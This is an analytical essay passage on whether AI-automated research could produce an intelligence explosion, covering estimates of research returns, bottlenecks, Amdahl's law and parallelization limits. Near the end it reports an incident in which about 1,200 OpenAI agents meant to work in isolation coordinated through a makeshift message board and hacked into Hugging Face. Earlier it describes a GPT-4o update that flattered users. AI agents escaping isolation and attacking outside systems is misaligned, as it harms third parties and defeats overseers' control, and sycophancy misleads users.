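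| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled about every | Median r | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

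Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. Its figure measures how much experience the system needs, not compute. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan under constraints such as a fixed budget.

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below it. The evidence for the SAT solver estimate is thin. Erdil and colleagues derived it from another paper's conclusion that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and assumed that hardware had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law. They also point out that a single observation is not enough to tell whether the model fits a field, so the true uncertainty is greater than the intervals suggest.

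Computer chess offers much richer data. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests per day and calculated efficiency from 255 measurements of the program's playing strength. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the simple ratio gives an r of about 2.4. But fitting the model to the whole history gave an r of only 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, which is too large to rule out a value above 1.

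The two chess figures differ so much because the simple ratio is reliable only when a field is near its steady path. A young project with many easy improvements left can exceed its long-run rate for a while, and dividing the growth rates during that period overestimates r. If r is 0.825, 23% annual growth in testing would eventually sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency, far below what Stockfish achieved.

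Language models may have the same problem, since the field is young and effort in it has grown very quickly. This gives people who expect a slowdown good reason to distrust simple ratios above 1. The chess estimate is also inconclusive. Developers may run more tests when they expect progress, which could bias the estimate in either direction, and one program's history is a narrow basis for predicting AI research.

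In March 2025, Forethought drew on most of these results to conclude that AI software probably improves faster than research effort grows. It treats computer vision as the most relevant of the fields that Erdil and colleagues studied. It also mentions preliminary analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, which estimated that r is at least as high for language models as for computer vision.

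As a broader check, Forethought used a survey of many families of algorithms. The median family became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7% a year, so r would be about 4. Forethought advises treating this number very cautiously. One reason for caution is that nearly half the families barely improved. Their r would be close to zero, though some may already have been near the best possible algorithm.

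Forethought then adjusts for progress that the efficiency figures omit. Techniques that improve a model after its main training run could as much as double r, and new capabilities could plausibly double it again. With these included, Forethought's best guess for r is 1 to 4. It lowers this to the 0.5 to 2 given earlier for fixed hardware, because past researchers had growing compute for their experiments. The upward adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and without them the evidence that r is above 1 is considerably weaker.

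### Counting the effort

Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the evidence again in February 2026 and reported that estimates of r for AI software are very uncertain and range from below 1 to above 1. Much of the uncertainty comes from how research effort is measured.

Paper counts are easy to get, but they miss work that crosses between fields. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, uses a technique called residual connections that came largely from computer vision. A count of papers on language processing leaves that work out. It also gives the same weight to a paper from a small university group as to one from a company with thousands of chips, and it does not directly count the people who build and train the models.

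OpenAI's spending and staffing provide an estimate of r that does not depend on counting papers. Between 2022 and 2025, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Compute accounts for roughly two-thirds of its research costs, and weighting the two inputs by their share of costs implies that research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. If the efficiency of language models tripled each year over the same period, r was about 0.96. Measuring effort by the number of papers on language processing instead puts r for language models well above 1.

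But a single company's staff and chips are also a poor measure of effort, because OpenAI's researchers learn from academics and other companies. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow measures often grow much faster than broad ones when a field is new, since they start from a smaller base. If the wider body of research OpenAI draws on only doubled each year, the same tripling of efficiency would give an r of about 1.6. Nobody knows exactly which outside work to include, and much academic research is irrelevant to language models.

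Headcounts can also overstate the growth of research effort, because the newest researchers may be less productive than the first ones. If so, a company that doubles its staff gets less than twice the research effort, and using its headcount makes r look too low. Spending can mislead in the same way, because rapid hiring drives up salaries. Leaving out compute makes r look too high if experiments grew much faster than the number of researchers, because an estimate based on people alone credits them with progress that also required more chips.

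These errors do not all bias estimates in the same direction, so correcting only one may not make an estimate more accurate. For example, adding compute to a headcount lowers r, but adding academic research may raise it again.

### How fast AI software improves

Researchers also disagree widely about how fast efficiency is growing. Ho collected estimates for language models that range from about 3-fold to about 20-fold a year. A 2024 study he led found 3-fold growth a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64. His main estimate from 2025 was 6-fold, and two other methods in the same work gave 10-fold and 20-fold. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found 3-fold growth in 2025, with an interval from 2 to 40. Ho's best guess is now about 10-fold a year, counting every kind of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

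There are two main ways to get such a number. The simpler one is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it, and fit a line to their training compute. Companies often do not disclose their compute, so the line may rest on only a handful of models and can be implausibly steep. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that reduction repeated every month for a year, efficiency would rise about 244-million-fold.

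The other way is to fit a statistical model that relates compute, performance and time. This uses more of the data but depends on more assumptions. In one of his papers, Ho assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill pointed out that software quality clearly differs between companies, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. These studies compare models using standard tests called benchmarks, which add another source of error because companies can train models to do well on them without improving their performance on real work by the same amount.

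Ho still finds it likely that efficiency rises several-fold a year, because different methods give gains of that size. He notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as the company's earlier GPT-3 but scored far better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests that efficiency rose 2- to 5-fold a year. The 700-fold fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2, mentioned above, works out at about 2.5-fold a year. That is well below Ho's best guess, but it measures only how well a model predicts text, and Cunningham and colleagues say a fuller account would also cover the useful abilities that come with it.

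The answer can depend on which estimate is used. If efficiency and effort both triple each year, they double equally often, so r is 1. If efficiency instead rises tenfold each year while effort still triples, efficiency doubles 3.32 times a year and effort doubles 1.58 times, so r is about 2.1. The table gives r for other combinations, assuming steady growth rates.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Effort doubles each year | Effort triples each year | Effort grows fivefold each year |
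|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 50-fold | 5.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

If effort triples each year, Ho's 80% interval for efficiency gives an r between 0.6 and 3.6, which is compatible with both hypotheses. His central guess of 10-fold favours the acceleration hypothesis, but he is unsure how fast efficiency improved before companies began putting much more work into the later stages of training. If the 10-fold rate is recent, combining it with an older, slower growth rate for effort would overstate r.

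### Better data instead of new algorithms

A 10-fold yearly gain is hard to reconcile with how little the design of language models seems to have changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its software should be about a million times more efficient. It has several newer design features, but Ho doubts that they could account for such a large gain.

He thinks better training data explains much of the difference, and says the researcher Beren Millidge has made the best case for this view. Early language models learned from barely filtered web pages. Companies now filter and process their data heavily, and add synthetic data, which other AI models generate for the skills the companies want to improve. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

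Distillation, a related technique that trains a small model to imitate a larger one, shows how large the savings from data can be. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied and needed only 3% of the compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation also needs a better model to copy, so by itself it reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without extending what the best models can do. To the extent that measured efficiency gains come from distillation, they overstate the kind of progress that would sustain a feedback loop.

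Ho isn't fully convinced that data explains the estimates of very fast progress, because some studies still found such progress after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. Another part of the explanation may be that a few changes to algorithms save more compute as models get larger.

If data does account for much of the gain, the measure of effort should also include the work of writing, checking and grading training material. Estimates based on papers, staff and chips leave this work out. If spending on it grew faster than spending on staff and chips, total effort grew faster than these estimates assume, and r should be lower.

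The need for better data does not necessarily support the slowdown hypothesis, though, because AI systems may be able to produce much of that data themselves, for example by building practice tasks with automatic scoring. Ho thinks this alone might drive a software intelligence explosion. AI systems could do this work on a fixed stock of chips. Data that only human experts can supply would limit progress much more firmly, because the number of experts does not double when AI software becomes twice as efficient.

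### Why a positive β is not enough

People who expect a slowdown can fairly claim that β is positive almost everywhere anyone has measured it. Cunningham and colleagues read the existing studies this way, for AI software as well as for industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Erdil and colleagues allowed only positive values of β in their estimates for vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming, so these four results could not have contradicted the claim. They also say that someone who rejects the usual measure of research effort could reasonably reject the large β estimated for the US economy. Chess is a better test, since its estimated β is about 0.48 with a standard error of 0.07.

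A positive β does not show that r is below 1, because r also depends on λ, the effect of extra effort at a given time. Erdil and colleagues put β for computer vision at about 1, roughly twice the value for chess, so ideas appear to get harder to find more quickly in vision. Yet r is 1.4 in vision and 0.8 in chess, because λ is about 1.4 in vision and 0.4 in chess. A λ of 1.4 is hard to take literally, since it would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. It probably reflects how poorly the data separate λ from β. The 90% interval for β in vision runs from 0.2 to 4. The interval for r is much narrower, but it includes 1.

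A defender of the slowdown hypothesis therefore has to show either that past effort grew faster than efficiency, or that r will fall below its past value once AI systems do the research on a fixed supply of compute. The first might be true because existing estimates leave out the work that goes into data.

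## How a growing number of interdependent subfields can slow the whole

Estimates of r treat AI research as one field with one level of efficiency. But a company building a leading model has to combine work on pretraining (the long early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of general text), data, post-training, the infrastructure that keeps thousands of chips running, and evaluation. As these subfields grow, researchers may have to learn more before they can contribute anything new. Improvements that work separately may also become harder to combine.

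### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who devised the research equation) gives the standard account of the learning problem in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008). He starts from the fact that expertise is harder to hand over than a factory, which can change owners in a day, because a person is "born with little knowledge and absorbs information at a limited rate". As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. People can study for longer, which leaves less of their career for discovery, or they can learn a narrower area and rely on teammates for the rest. The microprocessor needed a team for this reason. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked on it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip, and Federico Faggin was probably the only person in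 the world who did.

Benjamin Jones looked for these responses in about 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors also became more specialised, as the chance that a solo inventor would switch technical fields from one patent to the next fell by about 6% per decade. Among some 56,000 inventors whose birth dates he could find, the age at first invention rose by about 0.66 years per decade. This last result is the least secure because those inventors were not a random sample.

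He also compared fields, measuring how much knowledge each invention required by the number of earlier patents behind it. Fields with deeper knowledge had larger teams and more specialised inventors, but the average age at first invention was about 29 in nearly every field. He argues that people won't train for longer in one field if another offers the same income for less study, so the deeper fields have narrower specialists.

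In his model, the burden of knowledge affects growth in much the same way as a shortage of easy ideas, so it raises β. Historical estimates of r therefore already include the burden researchers carried at the time. Lowering a measured r further to account for this burden counts the same effect twice, unless there is reason to think the burden will grow faster than before.

### Signs of the burden in AI papers

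Harrison (2024), in *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for two of these signs in AI research. He collected 5,186 technical papers published between 1983 and 2023 in 12 long-established journals and conferences, reasoning that a single venue's standards change little over time. He added 1,422 papers from 2012 onwards with more than 15 citations from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before formal publication.

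The average number of authors and the average number of references per paper both rose, and they rose faster in the arXiv papers than in the journals and conferences. Harrison takes the extra references as a sign that new work needs more background knowledge, and the extra authors as a sign that researchers divide this knowledge among themselves. He did not measure specialisation or the age at which people first publish. He also did not separate first-time authors from established ones, who may have more collaborators, but he put the chance that the trends would hold if he did at about 80%.

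In a comment on the study, Aaron Scher argued that academic habits could explain both trends. Universities now expect graduate students to produce more papers, and collaborating is one way to do that. Scher suspected that the number of papers had grown faster than the number of researchers, which would make ideas look easier to find. That comparison assumes a paper represents as much progress as it used to, which is doubtful if students are under pressure to publish more. Harrison replied that his wording had been too strong and that the results were only weak evidence. He bases his belief in a growing burden more on other data, such as the growth of patent teams, which academic norms cannot explain.

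His study modestly supports the claim that AI researchers have more to learn, but barely supports the claim that this has slowed the field. Erdil and colleagues' estimate of a nine-month doubling time for computer vision covers almost exactly the same years as the arXiv papers. The Effective Altruism Forum post *against the burden of knowledge* also points out that research productivity can fall for other reasons, such as scientific institutions wasting the extra resources they receive.

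### Whether AI systems carry the same burden

The burden of knowledge depends on how people learn, and AI systems learn differently. Every copy of a trained model starts with the same knowledge. Harrison, crediting the idea to Tom Houlden, suggests that an AI with general human-level ability could read all the relevant publications at once. If so, forecasts that treat such a system as replacing one human researcher may understate its effect.

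The burden is one of the leading explanations of why ideas get harder to find. If it accounts for part of β in human research, removing it would lower β and raise r, which would be a reason to expect faster progress once AI does the research.

It is hard to judge how much faster AI systems could learn these subfields than human researchers do, because much of what AI researchers know is unpublished. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, describes intuition and the ability to manage complexity as researchers' main assets. A finished model also has to learn about newer work, either through further training or by reading it each time it needs it. Training a model in one subject can also make it worse at another, so AI systems may face a version of human researchers' choice between breadth and depth.

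### Improvements that interfere with one another

OpenAI has described in unusual detail how changes to a model went wrong in combination. In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them in one model. This update included changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal that had been limiting flattery. One change, for example, rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

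Results from OpenAI's standard tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began a full withdrawal within days. It then planned to test for sycophancy, add a trial phase for some releases, and give hands-on checks more weight. This work takes effort away from new research. But the mistake set OpenAI back days rather than months, and it concerned the model's manner more than its abilities, so it is weak evidence that integration slows AI progress by much.

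Interactions between changes could add a lot of work if they multiply with the number of changes. Ten changes form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so a team that had to check every pair would do about four times as much work for twice as many changes. But most changes probably have little effect on one another, and a team can test the combined model first and look for the cause only if something goes wrong.

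Interference is also part of why Lambert finds the last few per cent of post-training so hard, since those gains must not ruin the model's performance on other tasks. He thinks the best researchers are those who can make many ideas work together.

Several experiments, mostly on small models, measure this interference directly by using reinforcement learning to improve a model in several domains, such as mathematics and conversation. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) compared training a model with four billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) in four domains separately with training it in all four together. Joint training gave clearly worse results in mathematics, conversation and following instructions, and slightly worse ones in coding.

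Training in one domain after another also has drawbacks. In *CARE-RL* (2026), a model of the same size gained 9.9 points at following instructions, then lost 1.9 of them during later training in conversation and mathematics. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that earlier training can also limit how much a model gains from later training in another domain. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training in other domains harmed performance in mathematics and science more than in logic and puzzles.

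But training a model in one subject can also improve its performance in another. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) reports that training a small model in mathematics raised its mathematics score from 40.15 to 48.14 and its question-answering score from 38.94 to 47.27. Training it in question answering afterwards raised its question-answering score by another six points and lowered its mathematics score by about 0.6 points, although another model in the same paper lost more.

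Researchers are also finding ways to reduce the harm. The method in *CARE-RL* raised the model's overall score from 48.3 to 50.7. Modular gradient surgery, published in February 2026, was the strongest existing method tested in *One Step, One Lead* that September, and the paper's new method scored 5.7% higher on a model with 30 billion parameters. Interference is therefore real, but these results do not establish that it gets worse as companies train larger models in more subjects, which it would have to do to cause a continuing slowdown.

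### When one part holds back the rest

One part of a system can also slow the whole without harming the others. Benjamin Jones (2025) later argued that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Cunningham and colleagues model one such bottleneck by dividing algorithmic efficiency into two parts, A1 and A2. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use compute. Their costs add up, so

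1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

If A1 and A2 both start at 2, each process uses half a unit of compute and A is 1. The table shows what happens if AI improves only A2.

| Improvement in A2 | Compute for the first process | Compute for the second process | A | Effect on A of a further 1% rise in A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Tenfold | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| Hundredfold | 0.5 | 0.005 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

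No improvement to A2 alone can take A past 2, because the first process still uses half a unit. AI capability and A2 still improve each other as A approaches this limit, but each round of this feedback loop adds less to A. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect such spurts because AI will very likely be better at some parts of model training than at others.

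The size of a spurt depends on the share of compute used by the process that AI can improve. Suppose AI does all the research on A2 using fixed chips, with λ = 1 and r = 1.4 for A2, while A1 stays the same. Under Cunningham and colleagues' condition, A's growth then speeds up only while the second process uses more than about 86% of the compute.

| Share of compute that the second process uses at first | Rise in A before its growth starts to slow | Upper limit on A, relative to the start |
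|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.4 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 14 times | 100 times |

At r = 1.4, growth in A would keep accelerating if AI could improve every process. If AI can't improve a process that uses a tenth of the compute, the acceleration ends after A has risen by about 40%. A can still rise a further sevenfold, but at a falling rate.

These assumptions are pessimistic, because A1 would probably improve too. Once the first process became the main bottleneck, a company would have reason to move people and chips towards improving it, and AI might begin to speed up that work as well. The gains from many improvements also multiply. If better data halves the number of training steps and a faster program halves the time per step, training takes a quarter of the time, and neither gain makes the other less valuable. The model is a better fit for separate stages, such as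 pretraining and reinforcement learning, because each uses its own share of the compute.

A part can also have little room for improvement. If a kernel, a small program that carries out a particular calculation on a chip, already runs at 50% efficiency, its speed can at most double. Even if that doubled the efficiency of an entire training run, the gain would equal less than four months of progress at the tenfold yearly rate that Anson Ho estimates. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so.

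Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI may help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster. They expect it to help less with designing new networks, where results are harder to check. If the parts that are easy to check also tend to have limited room for improvement, early measurements of AI's contribution will overstate what it can do later. Lambert similarly thinks AI's help with infrastructure will raise the speed and scale of experiments by a fixed amount.

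### Subfields that merge

The number of subfields does not always grow. In the early 2010s, researchers in computer vision, speech recognition and translation used quite different methods, so a specialist in one had a lot to learn before working in another. A team at Google introduced the transformer for translation in 2017, and within a few years researchers were using it for images and speech too. The computer scientist Richard Sutton described a broader pattern in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers repeatedly built human knowledge of a subject into their systems, which helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better.

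When subfields merge, newcomers no longer need to learn many of the older specialised techniques. Counts of authors and references, like Harrison's, don't measure this. An improvement to the shared method can also benefit every subject at once, so merging tends to reduce the burden of knowledge.

However, merging can make integration harder because subjects that share one model can interfere with one another, as the reinforcement learning experiments show. A translation program could not make a separate image-recognition program worse.

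### Fields that speed each other up

Separate fields can also help each other advance. Better software helps engineers design chips, for instance, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the economy as an "innovation network", in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. Higher output also pays for more research, which adds an economic feedback loop to the technological one. They find that growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

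Cunningham and colleagues describe the mathematics behind this condition. A matrix records, for each pair of fields, how much faster the first improves when the level of the second rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1.

Take two fields, software and chips, and suppose that a 1% rise in either field's level makes that field improve 0.8% faster. Each field alone would slow down, because 0.8 is below 1. If a 1% rise in either also makes the other improve 0.3% faster, the combined strength of these effects is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so both fields accelerate. If software helps chips but not the reverse, there is no loop between them and the combined strength stays at 0.8.

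An r below 1 for software alone would therefore not rule out acceleration in the wider system. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all of software research and 5% of other sectors produces a singularity within six years. This result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

This condition matters because a bottleneck is a part that AI cannot yet improve. In the two-part model, AI never helps with A1, so the acceleration ends. In the simulation, other sectors are at least slightly automated, and progress in one also helps the rest. The two models differ mainly in how soon AI's help reaches the slowest part. The simulation also relies on growing output to fund more research, so it does not show that better software could cause an explosion with a fixed stock of chips.

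### How to tell whether complexity is winning

Companies could measure how much gain is lost in integration by comparing the gain from a combined set of changes with what the separate tests predicted. Suppose ten changes each reduce training compute by 5%. If they do not interfere with each other, together they should reduce it by about 40%. If the combined reduction is only 25%, more than a third of the expected gain is lost. If this loss grew from one generation of models to the next, despite better tools, that would be strong evidence that complexity was growing faster than the companies' ability to manage it.

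Another sign would be a steady rise in the share of staff time and compute that companies spend on combining, testing and repairing existing work. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish staff numbers by role and seniority, and spending on experimental compute by research area over time. These figures could show whether effort is moving from new methods to upkeep, if companies report upkeep separately. Even then, complexity might not be the cause of the shift, since a company may test more because more people depend on its models.

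The most useful experiment on interference between subjects would repeat the comparison of joint and separate training at several model sizes and with a growing number of domains, using the best available remedy each time. A gap that widened as models grew and training covered more domains would support the slowdown hypothesis, while a constant or narrowing gap would mean that the remedies were keeping up with the interference.

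## Why more automated researchers may not mean faster research

Once AI can do the work of an expert researcher, a company could have far more researchers than it employs today. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day, and AI systems use roughly 500,000 on a research task that takes a person a working day. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, whereas leading AI companies now employ thousands.

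Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, doubts that a workforce of automated researchers would speed up research as much as standard models imply. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from a difference between goods and ideas. A factory owner who doubles the workers, machines and land at least doubles output, because the new half can copy the old one. But if two research teams make the same discovery, the second discovery adds almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can split the research into different useful tasks, work on them at the same time, and combine the results.

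### A ceiling on useful effort

The research equation already allows for some duplicated work through λ. But as long as λ is above 0, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. For example, if A doubles every year and λ = 0.5, about 2.8 billion times as many researchers could double it in ten minutes.

Trammell finds this implausible. He imagines trying to make a robot factory more productive. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls tools like this "parallelization technology", and his example from AI is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents on one project.

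He proposes that effective research input equals the raw input or the amount that parallelization technology can put to use, whichever is smaller. If a company can run 10 million AI researchers but can keep only 100,000 of them usefully busy, its effective input is 100,000. Doubling its chips would not raise that number, but a better way of dividing the work might double its progress.

Trammell thinks researchers were usually the scarcer input in the past. If so, research rarely reached the ceiling, so we can learn little about it from historical estimates of r. Chan and colleagues similarly note that economists have checked these models against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

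The limit might also take effect gradually. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in a note that credits Trammell, suggests that a growing AI workforce could first take the tasks that are easiest to split. Each additional group of researchers would then be left with tasks that are harder to split, so λ would fall as the workforce grew.

### The three cases

What happens after full automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

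1. The ceiling rises at least as fast as raw research input, so the standard result holds and an explosion follows if r is above 1.
2. The ceiling rises more slowly than raw input but faster than the technological frontier, so there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
3. The ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

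The research equation gives a simple version of these cases. On fixed chips, raw input doubles whenever A doubles. If the ceiling doubles φ (phi) times for each doubling of A, and φ is below 1, the ceiling limits research, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λφ−β). Growth therefore accelerates only if φ is above 1/r. The table uses r = 1.4, λ = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, with research starting at the ceiling.

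| Doublings of the ceiling per doubling of A | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 12, 9.8, 8.1, 6.6 | 4.8 years |
| 0.85 | 12, 10.9, 9.9, 9.0 | 6.8 years |
| 0.71 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 13.9, 16.2, 18.7 | 21 years |

Progress slows in calendar time only in the last row, which lies outside Trammell's three cases. Anyone who uses his argument to support the slowdown hypothesis has to claim that the ceiling rises as slowly as in that row. Trammell himself expects automated research to produce a technological explosion eventually, and says that parallelization limits may not even delay it.

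*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) has a theorem with the same threshold for a different problem, in which a company moves a growing share of its AI workforce from capabilities research to other work, such as safety. With r at about 1.39, exponential growth replaces the explosion if the company has diverted 47% of the workforce by the time capability has risen tenfold, and 85% by the time it has risen a thousandfold. The mathematics is the same if those agents are instead repeating what others have done. A constant loss has a much smaller effect. If half the agents were always redundant, the explosion would still come, but later.

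The ceiling also greatly affects forecasts of timing. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with historical values of λ and β, full automation would make progress ten times faster within about 17 months. If the ceiling rose by 0.85 doublings for every doubling of A, the same calculation would give about 35 months.

In Trammell's model, as in the standard approach, self-improvement on fixed inputs does not explode if r is below 1. His argument only weakens the inference that it will explode if r is above 1.

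### Experiments in sequence and thinkers in parallel

A company could not run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, however many chips it had. Trammell points out that even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many even to store. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try next based on what they have learned so far.

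He identifies two bottlenecks. One is the serial depth of experiments, meaning the chain of computations in which each step needs the result of the one before. Training works like this, because every adjustment to a model starts from the parameters that the previous adjustment left. A company with a thousand times as many chips can run a thousand times as many experiments, but it can't finish each one in a thousandth of the time. Faster chips would shorten the chain. (The length of a whole development cycle and the supply of compute for experiments are separate constraints.)

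Running more experiments in parallel still helps, because researchers can pick the best result before the next round. But this benefit can grow slowly with the number of experiments. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of 100 experiments is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9. Adding experiments helps more if a rare few produce enormous gains.

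The other bottleneck is coordination. A million AI researchers have to plan work that doesn't overlap, learn from one another's results, and combine their work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering that the effort spent on communication grows with the square of a team's size. Growing a team from 100 people to 1,000 raises the number of pairs of people from 4,950 to almost half a million.

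Automated researchers could avoid much of this overhead. Trammell notes that copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can also share code and experiment logs. A shared log replaces many separate conversations. But if each of a million agents adds a page a day, no agent can read the whole log, so the agents still need a way to determine which results are relevant to each of them.

Chan and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Large groups of agents can evidently coordinate with crude tools, but the incident doesn't show how much more they achieved than a smaller group would have.

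### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a 1967 result from computing, shows how much a small amount of sequential work can limit the speed-up from adding workers. Suppose a project takes one researcher 100 days, and 10 of those days are spent on steps that must be done in sequence. Ten researchers can split the other 90 days of work and finish in 19 days. A hundred need 10.9 days, and a million still need just over 10, so the speed-up can never exceed tenfold.

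The law also applies when AI accelerates only some of the work. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) gives the example of making 40% of the work 90 times faster. The whole job then gets done only about 65% faster, and even infinitely powerful AI could not raise this above 67%.

These formulas assume a fixed amount of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Gustafson's law (1988) as a counterpoint: people with more processors often take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A laboratory with more agents may likewise test many more ideas in each round, a gain that Amdahl's formula doesn't measure.

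The sequential or human share can also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a case where some tasks always remain for humans, but their share falls as AI improves. By Amdahl's formula, if that share starts at 10% and halves whenever A doubles, the maximum speed-up rises from 10x to 20x to 40x. Whether the limit stops an intelligence explosion then depends on how fast the limit rises, as with Trammell's ceiling.

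### Newman's objection to AI 2027

In 2025, Steve Newman, a software engineer who helped create what became Google Docs, used Amdahl's law to argue against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research by factors of 5, 25, 250 and eventually 2,000. These speed-ups are possible only if the work that AI doesn't accelerate makes up at most 20%, 4%, 0.4% and 0.05% of the total, respectively.

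Newman thought this unlikely because AI research includes many kinds of work, such as cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety. He imagined 200 activities that each take up at least 0.1% of the effort. If AI is superhuman at 190 of them but little or no help with the other ten, those ten make up at least 1% of the effort, so progress can be at most 100 times faster.

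*AI 2027* anticipated part of this, arguing that an AI with excellent judgement about which experiments to run could more than double progress even if it ran them no faster. Newman answered that this works if progress is the product of two factors, but that good choices cannot make up for every bottleneck in a process with hundreds of parts. Its authors replied that the ability to choose experiments multiplies the value of the rest of the work, and that they did not see it as many separate skills that AI would acquire at different times.

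Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Newman had misread the milestones. The scenario's "superhuman AI researcher" can by definition do the whole job of the best human researcher, faster and in many copies. Once such a system exists, no important research task still requires a human.

Greenblatt also distinguished between having more workers and having faster ones. A company with 900 times as much AI labour could run 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times faster. In Newman's example, even if extra workers were useless for the ten stubborn activities, AI that matched humans at them could still do them 30 times faster, which would raise the limit on the overall speed-up from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt also considered pure mathematics, which he assumed needs no computing for experiments. If a billion copies of each of the 1,000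 best mathematicians ran at 1,000 times human speed, he would expect progress to be more than 1,000 times faster. In his view, an objection to large speed-ups after full automation must therefore be based on the compute that experiments need.

Newman accepted that his use of Amdahl's law had mostly come from misunderstanding the milestones. He still had doubts about the period before full automation, when AI might be so poor at some tasks, perhaps including choosing experiments, that even huge numbers of fast copies would not help. Greenblatt thought the scenario's speed-ups were too high and expected a somewhat slower take-off than it describes.

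Greenblatt's appeal to the definition of a superhuman researcher answers Newman's version of the argument, which concerns tasks AI cannot do, but not Trammell's, which starts after AI can do every task. Faster thinking weakens the coordination bottleneck, since a company can get the same labour from fewer agents, but it shortens a training run on the same chips only if it leads to a better way to train. The mathematics example leaves out training runs, the part of AI research where Trammell's argument is strongest.

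### Agents that repeat each other's work

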